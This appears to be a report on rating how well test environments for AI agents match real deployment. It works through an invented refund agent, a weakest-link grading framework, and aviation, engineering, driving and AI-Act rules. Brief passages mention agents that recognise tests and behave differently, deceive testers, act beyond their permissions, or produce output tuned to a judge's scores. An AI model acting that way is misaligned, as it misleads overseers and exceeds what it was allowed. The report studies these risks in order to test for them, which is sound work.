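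An average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Adding one point for either timing or consequences raises it to about 1.67, but a manager worried about losses needs the improvement in consequences far more. A fidelity profile avoids both problems because a reader can look up the grades that a particular claim depends on.

Even one condition may need several grades. In one of the smart-home tests by Zhan and colleagues, an agent switched a light off and checked the result a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five trials, but a camera showed the light still on each time. Once the light had settled, all 30 trials in the set passed, including those five. A single success rate for the light would have combined the early failures with the later passes.

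Averaging over kinds of request causes a similar problem, because the mean can hide large differences in a few of them. If simulated and live success rates differ by 1 point for 95 kinds of request and by 60 points for the other five, the mean difference is only about 4 points. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) therefore describes a simulator by the whole distribution of these differences, including the rare large ones. Its method assumes a fixed set of unrelated scenarios, which suits survey questions better than conversations that build on one another. Even without this method, raters can report the few kinds of request with the largest differences alongside the mean.

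### Fifteen dimensions in three groups

Singh and colleagues provide the most complete scheme for combining separate grades into a verdict on a stated claim. They grade a test on fifteen dimensions, each in relation to that claim. Two of their terms come from control engineering. An actuator is a device that turns a command into movement, and a plant is the machinery or process under control.

| Group | Dimension | What the rater checks | A typical mistake |
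|---|---|---|---|
| Core evidence properties | Sensing and world fidelity | Whether sensor readings, surroundings and other actors match the target | Taking good-looking images for accurate sensors |
| | Controllability | Whether testers can vary scenarios, faults and attacks | Generating many scenarios from a narrow set of ingredients |
| | Observability | Whether logs capture hidden states, actions and outcomes | Omitting the variable that would explain a failure |
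| | Containment | Whether barriers limit harm during the test | Leaving the test connected to live operations |
| | Reproducibility | Whether someone else can rerun the test | Relying on online services that change |
| Cyber-physical realism and integration | Scenario portability | Whether a scenario runs the same way in another tool | Assuming that a file which opens elsewhere also behaves the same |
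| | Timing fidelity | Whether clocks, delays and deadlines match | Hiding missed deadlines behind fixed time steps |
| | Network realism | Whether connections, traffic and lost messages match | Inferring physical resilience from message records |
| | Actuator and plant realism | Whether the controlled machinery responds as it would in use | Assuming ideal motors |
| | Hardware and software integration | Whether the test includes production code and devices | Connecting a real controller to an unchecked model of the plant |
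| | Sim-to-real transfer evidence | How results compare with those in the real setting | Treating simulated success as proof |
| | Attack and fault injection | Whether the test includes credible attackers and faults | Choosing convenient faults |
| Scale, openness and accountability | Scalability | Whether there are enough runs for the claim | Mistaking the number of runs for coverage |
| | Openness and auditability | Whether reviewers can inspect code, data and logs | Hiding assumptions in proprietary parts |
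| | Governance records | Whether approvals and risk decisions trace back to evidence | Substituting paperwork for technical checks |

Only some of these dimensions concern fidelity. Grading them separately shows when a test shop is perfectly contained and fully logged but still a bad copy of the real one.

Singh and colleagues designed the framework mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, so it needs adapting for the refund agent. Simulated customers come under the first dimension, which includes the behaviour of surrounding actors. The payment service is the nearest equivalent of a plant because it carries out the agent's commands. The framework has no separate dimension for length of operation, which matters a great deal for agents. The six conditions graded above replace the framework's physical conditions with ones that suit text and tools, but the rater still has to grade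 the framework's other dimensions, such as observability and transfer, separately.

### What each grade requires

Singh and colleagues grade in words because they think numbers would imply more precision than the evidence usually supports. The numbers 3 to 0 above correspond to Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent. The refund tool examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Evidence | Example for the refund tool |
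|---|---|---|
| Strong | Documented measurements and records that others can review | A preserved comparison of several hundred replies with live ones |
| Moderate | A documented and plausible capability, with incomplete validation, calibration, replication or records | A tool that follows the live specification, with only ten replies compared |
| Weak | Partial or indirect evidence, reliance on undocumented parts, or neglect of what matters most in deployment | A tool that handles only full refunds when most live refunds are partial |
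| Absent | The necessary capability or record does not exist | No refund tool; the agent only describes what it would do |
| Unclear | Too little public evidence to judge | A report that mentions "a refund tool" and gives no details |

Under this rubric, the grade reflects how close a match the engineers can demonstrate, which may understate the actual match. Even an exact copy of the live tool doesn't get a Strong if nobody has compared the two.

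Raters must not raise or lower an Unclear grade by intuition. They treat it as Absent when deciding whether a claim has support, but should still record it as Unclear in the profile because the two grades have different remedies. Building a missing refund tool takes weeks, while writing a missing description may take an afternoon.

### The weakest-link rule

To combine the grades, Singh and colleagues first list the dimensions whose failure would, on its own, invalidate the claim. The lowest grade on that list is the most that the evidence can support:

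L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

Here D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) is the list of necessary dimensions, e(d) is the grade of dimension d, and L(D) is the cap on the claim. The cap rises only when the necessary dimension with the lowest grade improves, and if two share that grade, both have to improve. When a test proceeds in stages, such as from simulation to a laboratory to the field, each step between stages also counts as a necessary link.

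The cap applies to the evidence, not the agent's performance. If an agent fails badly in an environment with Strong grades throughout, that failure is well supported, just as a success would be.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to the web agent whose high scores in WebArena and ToolSandbox are meant to show that it is safe on real accounts. They name five grades as decisive.

| Dimension | Grade |
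|---|---|
| Observability | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Strong |
| Attack injection | Weak |
| Transfer of consequences to real accounts | Weak |
| Containment on real accounts | Absent |

With the numbers used above, these grades average 8/5, or 1.6, slightly better than the refund shop. But the cap is Absent, because task success doesn't show whether an agent also opened files, used credentials or called services without permission. Testing the limits on real accounts would raise the cap only to Weak, because the other two dimensions would keep it there. Singh and colleagues' other three examples, a driving system, an attack detector for water plants and a robot arm, all have a cap of Weak, so the tool-using agent ranks lowest of the four.

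To improve the grades for such agents, Singh and colleagues suggest tools with narrowly defined powers, a list of permissions, snapshots of the environment's state, and tests with planted secrets that the agent should not reveal. Their narrower claim covers only task completion with the sandboxed tools, and it could be graded Strong if every dimension it still depends on were graded Strong.

### Three claims about the refund agent

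The same six grades give a different cap for each claim the shop's manager might want to make.

| Claim | Necessary conditions | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the refund policy correctly to single requests | Tool behaviour 3, data 2 | 2, Moderate |
| The agent resists persistent customers over several weeks | Tool behaviour 3, data 2, customer behaviour 1, length of operation 1 | 1, Weak |
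| Total losses from wrong refunds in live use stay below a stated amount | All six, including consequences 0 | 0, Absent |

The easiest way to improve the first claim's rating is to check whether changing the names damaged any records, which could raise the cap to Strong. For the second claim, the engineers need both tougher customers and longer runs, since either alone would leave the cap at Weak. The third claim has no support. Even if the engineers worked out the cost of every wrong refund and earned a 3 for consequences, its cap would only rise to Weak.

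These caps cover only the match between the two shops. Under the full framework, a claim about live conversations also needs transfer evidence. If the shop has never run a pilot, the transfer grade is Absent, which caps all three claims at Absent. After a successful pilot, the first claim could reach Moderate at most, unless the data grade also improves.

### Who decides what is relevant

The verdict depends heavily on which conditions the rater lists. The first claim gets a Moderate because its list omits customer behaviour. But a real customer may give the wrong order number even in a single short request. If the rater decides this matters and adds customer behaviour to the list, the cap falls to Weak, although the test shop hasn't changed.

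Singh and colleagues say the list should come from an argument about hazards and attackers that gives a reason for each entry, and from industry standards where they exist. This works fairly well for cars. For tool-using agents, they acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that no standard yet settles the question. That makes a verdict about these agents easier to dispute. A team can reduce the problem by having someone write the list before seeing any grades.

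The list of conditions is also the easiest place to cheat. To inflate the verdict on persistent customers by changing grades, someone would have to raise the grades of both Weak conditions. Deleting those conditions from the list would also raise the cap to Moderate while leaving every remaining grade accurate. Singh and colleagues therefore want a separate review of the claim's scope.

### Interactions and missing probabilities

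Taking the minimum doesn't account for how many conditions a claim depends on. Suppose each necessary condition has a 10% chance of containing a fault that invalidates the claim, independently of the others. A claim with one condition then has a 90% chance of having no such fault, while a claim with six has a 53% chance (0.9⁶). The rule would still give both the same cap.

Singh and colleagues accept this limit. They called the cap a conservative lower bound in the earlier version of their paper, but in the current version they say the rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on reliability. The correction is right, because a cap only limits what a reader may conclude.

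Zhan and colleagues do estimate a probability, though for much narrower claims. Their false clearance risk is the chance that a property fails in the real setting after the simulator has passed it:

FCR = Pr(real result = fail | simulated result = pass)

With the light still on a tenth of a second after the command, all five trials failed, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100% for the failure rate. Once the light had settled, none of the 30 trials failed, which gives an interval of 0% to 12%. Both intervals describe repeated trials in one home, so they don't apply to homes in general.

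Interactions can also make the rule too lenient. The engineers could get a Strong grade for customer behaviour by testing pushy customers in short conversations, and another for length by testing polite customers over several weeks. They would still have no evidence about a pushy customer who returns every day for a month, which is what the second claim concerns. Singh and colleagues say that Strong grades don't jointly prove a claim and that the written argument has to address interactions. For the refund agent, this means testing the difficult combination directly.

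The definition leaves out safeguards that back each other up. Suppose the refund tool and the payment service each block refunds above 200 euros. If either limit fails, the other still works, so neither is necessary on its own and the list includes neither. But if both fail, the claim no longer holds. A rater could treat the pair as one entry and give it the higher of the two grades, provided that the limits don't share a weakness, such as a common settings file.

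### When a safeguard does the work

The rule can seem too strict for a shop with good safeguards. A manager might reasonably ask why the behaviour of simulated customers matters if the payment service caps payouts at 2,000 euros a day, whatever the agent requests.

Singh and colleagues reply that a safeguard changes the claim. With the refund limit in place, the manager can claim that daily losses from refunds will not exceed 2,000 euros. That claim depends on whether the limit works, not on how customers behave. The limit doesn't raise any of the old grades, and it needs its own evidence that it counts every refund, acts before the money leaves, and stays in force when several refunds arrive at once. The engineers have to provide that evidence.

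A safeguard also has to be independent of the agent's mistakes. If the payment service reads the day's total from a record that the agent can edit, the agent's errors can let refunds exceed the limit. A program that adds up the refunds at midnight is independent of the agent, but it runs too late to prevent this.

The new claim is also weaker than the one the manager wanted. A limit of 2,000 euros a day allows losses of up to 730,000 euros a year, and the agent could stay within it while refunding the wrong customers every day. For a shop that can't afford this, customer behaviour still matters.

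### Who assigned the grades

Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves. They also compared eleven families of test environments, from robot simulators to supervised regulatory trials, and none received a Strong for world fidelity, actuator and plant realism, or transfer evidence. That comparison has no row for tool-using agents, so the web agent is the framework's only worked example of one.

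Singh and colleagues based the families' grades on published descriptions of typical platforms. They publish their criteria, reasons and sources so that others can challenge a grade, and they say that any particular test needs its own profile. They also say in the earlier version of the paper that no independent panel made the assessment, so there is no measurement of how often a second rater would agree.

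Some disagreement would remain even with a panel. The first axiom in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) is that judgements of fidelity are necessarily subjective, partly because the result depends on the chosen method of comparison. Independent raters can still show where this subjectivity changes a verdict. In the refund shop, a disagreement about data may change the cap on the first claim, but a disagreement about timing does not.

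### From a cap to a decision

To turn a cap of Moderate into a decision, someone has to say what grade the decision requires. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues separate the level of rigour that a use requires from the level that the modellers achieved. The shop's manager could likewise require Moderate for a pilot with small refunds and Strong for a full launch. The manager should set these levels before seeing the grades, because anyone who has already seen a Moderate grade may be tempted to decide that Moderate is enough.

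*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), on learned simulators, similarly argues that a simulator should be faithful enough for its declared use, not as realistic as possible. With that aim, the engineers know when they can stop improving the test shop.

A reader needs more than the cap to check a verdict. NASA's draft handbook on models and simulations (2013) puts the best estimate first, then its uncertainty and caveats, and then the credibility assessment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), on reporting AI evaluations, has categories for the deployment context, mismatches with real use, and monitoring after launch. Zhan and colleagues also report how many trials they could not judge, because discarding difficult trials without reporting them can produce almost perfect agreement. Their result card ends with one of three verdicts: clear if the evidence supports the simulator's pass,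 abstain if the evidence is inadequate, and escalate if passes in the simulator have failed in reality.

The following one-page form combines these elements. The entries are invented and cover the first claim about the refund agent.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given one clearly stated request, the live agent makes a forbidden refund in fewer than three conversations in 100 |
| System | Model and version; instructions; three tools; permission to refund up to 200 euros |
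| Test environment | Test shop, version 4; orders copied on 1 September; model and instructions for the simulated customers |
| Necessary conditions | Tool behaviour Strong; data Moderate |
| Conditions left out, with reasons | Timing: the claim excludes repeated refunds. Customer behaviour: it covers only clear requests. Length: it covers single conversations. Consequences: it counts refunds, not money |
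| Other necessary evidence | Observability Strong; transfer Absent, because there has been no pilot |
| Required level and cap | Required: Moderate. Cap from the environment: Moderate. Cap on the live claim: Absent |
| Result | No forbidden refunds in 920 runs of 115 scripts; no runs discarded |
| Uncertainty | Upper 95% limit of 2.6% if repeated runs of a script add no information |
| Signs of a test | The agent mentioned a test in four runs |
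| Safeguards the claim relies on | None |
| Supported claim | The agent made no forbidden refunds on the scripted requests in the test shop |
| Verdict | Abstain on the live claim and run a pilot |
| Raters | The head of the refunds team chose the conditions; an engineer who did not build the shop graded them |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, tools, permissions, customers or refund policy |

The entry for omitted conditions deserves the most attention from a reviewer. Each reason for omitting a condition slightly narrows the claim, and a manager who reads only the result could easily apply it to angry customers with complicated requests, even though the test didn't include them.

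### When a rating lapses

A rating describes one agent in one environment, and either can change. Zhan and colleagues apply a strict principle that researchers must establish the result again if any part of the test setup changes. In practice, a change often affects only some of the grades.

| Change | What the rater has to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions for the agent | All test results, signs of test recognition, and any simulated replies to actions the old agent never took |
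| New tool | Tool behaviour, timing and the list of necessary conditions |
| Wider permissions | Consequences, containment and every safeguard |
| New user group | Customer behaviour and transfer evidence |
| New model for simulated customers or tools | The grades for those parts, and all results that depend on them |
| New refund policy or payment service | Data, tool behaviour and the scoring program |

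A new agent can affect the environment's grades because it may do things the old agent never did. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* recommends checking a learned simulator on the actions chosen by the system under test. For example, an emulated refund tool may have been accurate for full refunds, the only kind the old agent issued. If the new agent splits a refund between two cards, nobody knows whether the tool's reply is realistic.

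The change can even affect how much of a test is usable. When Zhan and colleagues changed the model behind one of their agents, along with its provider and serving software, the share of the agent's runs that followed the intended scenarios rose to 100%, from between 52% and 88%. Because all three changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

Replacing the model that simulates the environment can turn a pass into a failure. In *OccuBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed a hospital task when Gemini Flash simulated the hospital and failed it when GPT-5.2 did. Faulty simulators invented rooms, left staff off a roster or enforced rules that weren't in the specification, so agents with a correct strategy still failed. Qwen 3.5 Plus was a more capable replacement and did less damage, with 24 of 28 pairs of agents keeping the order they had under Gemini Flash. *OccuBench*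 recommends checking a new simulator's quality before using it, or confirming again that every task has a solution.

Singh and colleagues suggest recording what triggered each new check and which claims still held afterwards. For instance, if the shop starts selling in another country, the comparison of refund tools may still hold while the grade for customer behaviour no longer does.

The shop doesn't control every change. The payment company may alter an error message, or a provider may update a model without changing its name. The engineers can catch many of these changes by sending the same fifty harmless requests to the live and test tools every week and comparing the replies. If a new difference appears, they know which grade to suspend while they look for the cause.

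## What standards and regulators ask for

Aviation, engineering and car regulation each have an established way to judge a simulation, but the main rules and guidance for testing AI agents contain no comparable grade. Some regulators also decide when a simulator's rating lapses. In the United States, the operator of a flight simulator must repeat a set of measured tests every year, and the simulator automatically loses its approval if anyone moves it to another location, however close.

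### Flight simulators and their permitted tasks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the simulators that pilots may use to earn or renew their qualifications. Its binding rules are in *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). The simulator's sponsor, an airline or training school, applies for approval at a specific level and must supply the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data as the reference. If these data don't support the application, the FAA can ask for more, including new test flights.

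Objective tests compare the simulator's measurements with the reference data. In a normal climb, for example, a full flight simulator's rate of climb may differ from the aircraft's by 5% or 100 feet per minute, whichever is more lenient. In the subjective tests, a pilot qualified on the aircraft flies every task listed for that level and confirms that the simulator handles like the aircraft within its normal operating range. The sponsor chooses this pilot, so the FAA's own evaluation, which includes both kinds of test, is more independent.

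If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that specifies the aircraft model and equipment, the simulator's level, the training tasks it covers and any exclusions. A sponsor who wants to use the simulator for something else has to apply again, and the FAA decides how much of the evaluation to repeat.

No one may knowingly use a simulator for a manoeuvre that requires a missing or broken component, but other training can continue. The sponsor must keep a list of such faults where users can see it, and normally has 30 days to repair them. The same rule would suit the imaginary test shop. If its refund tool stopped simulating lost replies, the engineers could no longer test for double refunds, but they could still test whether the agent applies the 30-day return limit.

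The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, bases its simulator requirements on training tasks. Its *Manual of Criteria for the Qualification of Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2015) specifies which features a simulator needs for each task and how faithful each feature must be. Features such as the flight controls, the sound and the view from the cockpit can be absent, generic, representative of a class of aircraft, or specific to one model. ICAO defines seven standard devices for common types of training, but an operator can also put together requirements "à la carte" from the list of tasks.

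Under such a scheme, testing whether the refund agent applies the return limit would require order records specific to the shop, but generic simulated customers might be enough. Testing whether the agent gives in to persistent customers would require simulated customers who behave like the shop's own.

ICAO's manual is guidance, and national authorities decide how to use it. Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department accepts ICAO, European or FAA criteria, but makes the final decision itself and requires regular checks that the simulator is still faithful.

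A flight simulator that the FAA approved before 31 May 2016 can generally stay under its original test standards as long as it still meets them. This spares owners from rebuilding expensive equipment, but it means that two simulators with the same label may have passed different tests. A common rating for AI test environments would need to include the version of the standard as well as the grade.

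### Engineering models and the cost of an error

Under NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, engineers first place each model on a grid by how much a decision relies on it and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Models that are high on both scales are clear candidates for the full standard, those that are low on both generally aren't, and managers decide about the cases in between. Like other engineering standards, NASA's has no fixed list of permitted tasks.

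The standard then grades the evidence on a scale from 0 to 4 for factors such as validation, the origin of the input data and uncertainty in the results. Blattnig and colleagues' proposal to separate required rigour from achieved rigour also comes from this work at NASA.

ASME V&V 40, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, is a standard for computer models of medical devices. The manufacturer first writes down the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious an error would be. The manufacturer then sets a goal for each kind of evidence, with stricter goals for higher risk.

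Suppose a manufacturer simulates the stress on a hip implant. The simulation has little influence if the manufacturer also bends real implants in a laboratory until they break. If the simulation replaces that test, it needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake in it could put a weak implant in a patient.

The refund agent's test shop would likewise need less evidence if a clerk still checked every refund after launch, and much more if the manager relied on the test results alone to remove the 200-euro limit per refund.

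This approach prevents a lot of unnecessary work, but someone has to estimate the consequences correctly. That is easier for an implant with one purpose than for an agent that can send emails, edit files and spend money. The agent's developers may not know which of these actions a customer will allow.

### Driving simulations and the manufacturer's case

Driving simulations are closer to tests of AI agents than training simulators are, because they test a machine rather than train a person. In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a fully automated vehicle, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets binding rules for simulated evidence. The regulation's original text lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's intended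 operating conditions. The assessment defines the uses for which the manufacturer may rely on the simulation.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses measures to compare with reality, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the brakes begin to act. The required accuracy can differ between simulations, so the manufacturer also sets a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. For example, a simulated car that starts braking a tenth of a second too early at 50 km/h will stop about 1.4 metres sooner than the real one. This hardly matters if the obstacle is 60 metres away, but if the obstacle is close, the simulation can show a near miss where the real car would collide.

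The manufacturer also has to find out which inputs affect the results most. It estimates the uncertainty in the data and in the model's parameters and assumptions, then works out how much uncertainty these cause together in the results. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. If the simulation includes random events, it must also be possible to repeat any run exactly. The shop's engineers could use the same procedure by, for example, raising the share of lost replies from 0% to 5% and recording how much the number of double refunds changes. If it changes a lot, they need an accurate figure for the share of lost replies from the live logs.

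A "simulation handbook" documents all of this. The approval authority assesses the documents and can run physical tests of the complete simulation tool. Under the regulation's March 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, approval authorities or their technical services do the assessment. In addition to simulation, the vehicle has to handle physical tests such as another car cutting into its lane.

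After approval, manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and send the authority a yearly safety report. The yearly report must show no inconsistencies with the safety performance assessed before launch. The law therefore requires a form of transfer evidence, although this evidence is available only after the vehicle is on the road.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted similar rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. The rules come in two sets, for two groups of countries with different approval systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, analyses the draft of one set. Under that draft, authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable, and could demand demonstrations,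 audits or more tests. The draft has no numerical performance thresholds and doesn't automatically change the law in any country.

The other set is a UN Regulation under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July describes it as a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance systems, number 171, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests, as published on EUR-Lex.

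Both new sets of rules rely more on a safety case than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting records published with *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. An amendment proposed in June in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This documentation would be similar to the list of omitted conditions in a fidelity profile.

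The consequences of a poor result differ a great deal between these schemes.

| Scheme | What the assessment covers | Who checks it | What a poor result prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rules (binding) | The whole simulator and its listed tasks | The sponsor, then the FAA | Use of the simulator for official training or tests in the affected tasks |
| ICAO manual (guidance) | Each feature, compared with what a task needs | The national aviation authority | Approval for that task, if the authority applies the manual |
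| NASA-STD-7009 (NASA's internal standard) | The evidence behind a model and its results | The project team and NASA's technical authorities | Nothing automatically; the decision-maker receives the assessment with the result |
| ASME V&V 40 (voluntary) | The evidence for one use of a model | The manufacturer, then the regulator that reviews the device | Reliance on the model for that question, unless the manufacturer adds evidence |
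| EU driving rules (binding) | The credibility of the simulation for a stated range of uses | The approval authority or its technical service | Reliance on simulated results beyond that range, and approval if no other evidence fills the gap |

### What the rules require of AI tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it classes as models with systemic risk. They must use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art and include adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail. The Act doesn't specify how closely a test environment must match deployment.

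The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity here means that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The code suggests that developers can demonstrate this by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use.

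This is the closest any of these AI documents comes to a duty to declare a mismatch. But the code lists the declaration only as an example of suitable evidence, and sets no common form or scale for it. Signatories also undertake to give the model tools like those it will have in deployment, and to reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. These commitments apply to the model's developer, not to a shop that buys access to the model and builds a refund agent with it.

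The AI Act also requires EU countries to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Here, "sandbox" means a supervised procedure, not an isolated computer. Companies choose whether to apply. Afterward, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence that it complies with the law. These sandboxes help regulators learn and allow supervised pilots, but Singh and colleagues don't count them as technical validation.

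Separate provisions cover tests on real people outside a sandbox for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The developer needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These limits protect participants but can make the test less like deployment. An applicant who knows the employer can disregard the result may answer differently from one whose job depends on it. The refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so these provisions wouldn't apply to its pilot, but consumer and data protection law still would.

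The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to deployment, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. Singh and colleagues also point to NIST's work on testing and evaluation, which connects measurements to the context in which people will use the system. Neither the framework nor this work prescribes a way to grade how similar test conditions are to deployment.

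Singapore tried out agents before writing detailed rules for them. Google and three government agencies ran a sandbox for about four months, starting in August 2025, with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses. One agent checked government websites and found inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that staff had planted. Another tested the safety of chatbots, and a third guided people through applications for social assistance.

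Planting faults is a good way to test an agent because the testers know what it should find. But staff may plant faults that are easier to spot than accidental ones, and the agency's summary gives no success rates for either kind. According to the summary, screenshots may not be accurate enough when a page contains a lot of information, and this mismatch matters to a rater.

The participants recommend controlled tests followed by a gradual launch. They also suggest that people approve high-risk actions in advance and review lower-risk ones afterwards if they can be reversed. For the refund agent, a wrong refusal is easy to correct the next day, but money sent to a dishonest customer may be impossible to recover. These recommendations are not legally binding.

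### Why the simulator schemes don't transfer directly

Simulator approval works best when the task is stable. Landing an aircraft involves largely the same steps from year to year, so the FAA can list it and test it. A refund agent with three tools also has a fairly stable task, at least until the shop changes its policy. A general-purpose agent has no stable task, because one user may ask it to book a flight and the next to repair a database, and no list of approved tasks will cover everything people try. Regulators could still approve an environment for a narrow claim about one task, but they couldn't approve it for "general use" the way the FAA approves a simulator for a particular aircraft.

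Approving a simulator also requires a reference to compare it with. Every aircraft of a given model follows the same certified design, so the manufacturer's flight tests can serve as the reference for simulators all over the world. The refund shop can use its own live systems and logs, but another shop's orders, tools and customers will differ. The company that developed the underlying model may have thousands of these shops as customers and can't choose one of them as the standard.

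Before an agent launches, nobody has a record of how customers treat it. The FAA faces a similar problem with new aircraft, and it can approve a simulator based on predicted data if a limited set of flight tests supports the predictions. This interim approval normally expires after two years, and the simulator's sponsor has to apply again with the final data. A rating for an agent's test environment could work the same way, with a pilot deployment in place of the first flight tests and a short expiry date.

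Engineers can set measurable tolerances for only some of an agent's deployment conditions. They can measure a tool's delays, the share of lost replies and how often customers object to a refusal, then decide how much difference between the simulation and deployment is acceptable, as car manufacturers do. But fields such as the delivery date must match exactly, and a simulated conversation requires a judgement about whether a real customer might have said the same thing.

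Flight simulator training counts even though pilots know they are in a simulator. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so a scheme for agents would need to check whether they can recognise the test, which none of the simulator schemes does.

### The case for a common scheme

A common scheme would make tests from different companies easier to compare. A shop choosing between two refund agents may find that both developers advertise "realistic testing", although one used logged customer conversations and the other used ten invented ones. If both had to complete the same fidelity profile, the shop could see the difference without investigating either environment.

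A developer that publishes a long list of missing conditions can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the developer's test is better, so each company has an incentive to stay silent. A legal duty to publish the profile removes this disadvantage because every company has to disclose the same things.

A duty could also give outsiders the right to check the evidence on agent environments, much of which comes from the people who built them. European authorities can test a car manufacturer's simulation themselves. If several countries accepted the same evidence, developers wouldn't have to repeat the work for each one. UNECE gives this reason for its driving rules, which it expects to keep countries from adopting different approaches.

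### The case against it

Cost is the most immediate objection. An airline can spread the cost of testing a simulator over many pilots and years of use, but an agent's environment may change every few months. If an independent assessment costs 30,000 euros and the test shop needs four a year, the shop would spend 120,000 euros annually, possibly more than it loses through wrong refunds. A small shop might instead buy a cheaper, ready-made environment that already has a certificate. But that environment would have someone else's orders and policy, so the rule could reduce the fidelity it was supposed to improve.

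An official grade can also create false confidence. People may remember that a regulator approved the test environment but forget which tasks the approval covered, or assume that the agent itself passed. After the vote on the UN driving rules, the international motoring federation FIA warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. The FAA limits such misunderstandings by tying approval to specific tasks, but this requires a list of tasks.

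Developers may also tune their environments to score well on the scale. If engineers know which fifty requests an assessor sends to a test tool, they can perfect those replies and neglect the rest. The reassuring phrases in the Qwen Team's simulator came from similar tuning to a judge's scores.

Secret checks help only with common faults. If 10% of a tool's replies are wrong and an assessor checks 30 at random, the chance of missing every fault is about 4% (0.9³⁰). If only 1% are wrong, that chance is about 74% (0.99³⁰). Assessors would therefore also have to look deliberately for rare faults, which takes more time and people who know the live system well.

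A fixed scale could become outdated too. If the law had measured realism by the type of environment, a live website would get the top grade even if the agent could tell it was being tested. Changing the scale would correct this, but older ratings would no longer be comparable with new ones.

### A duty to declare instead of a required grade

These objections are stronger against a compulsory minimum grade than against a compulsory declaration. To set a minimum grade, regulators must know which score is high enough, and there is still little evidence that grades predict how agents behave in real use. Setting a minimum is hard even in car regulation, where engineers can measure most of the relevant quantities. Participants at a workshop in May 2026 discussed extending the rules on virtual testing to other vehicle regulations, and the feedback in UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)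 still lists credibility levels and safety margins among the points that need agreement.

A declaration would require less of the developer, which would only have to publish its claim and a fidelity profile that includes the conditions it left out. An authority could check a sample of declarations and, as with automated vehicles, require the developer to report later whether real use matched the test. Developers could still choose a flattering list of conditions, so the authority would need the power to add to it.

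The duty could also depend on the possible harm, as in NASA's standard. An agent that pays out pensions or changes patients' prescriptions would need a full declaration with an independent check. The refund agent, with its limit of 200 euros, probably wouldn't need one, although the manager would still have good reason to ask the engineers for the same information.
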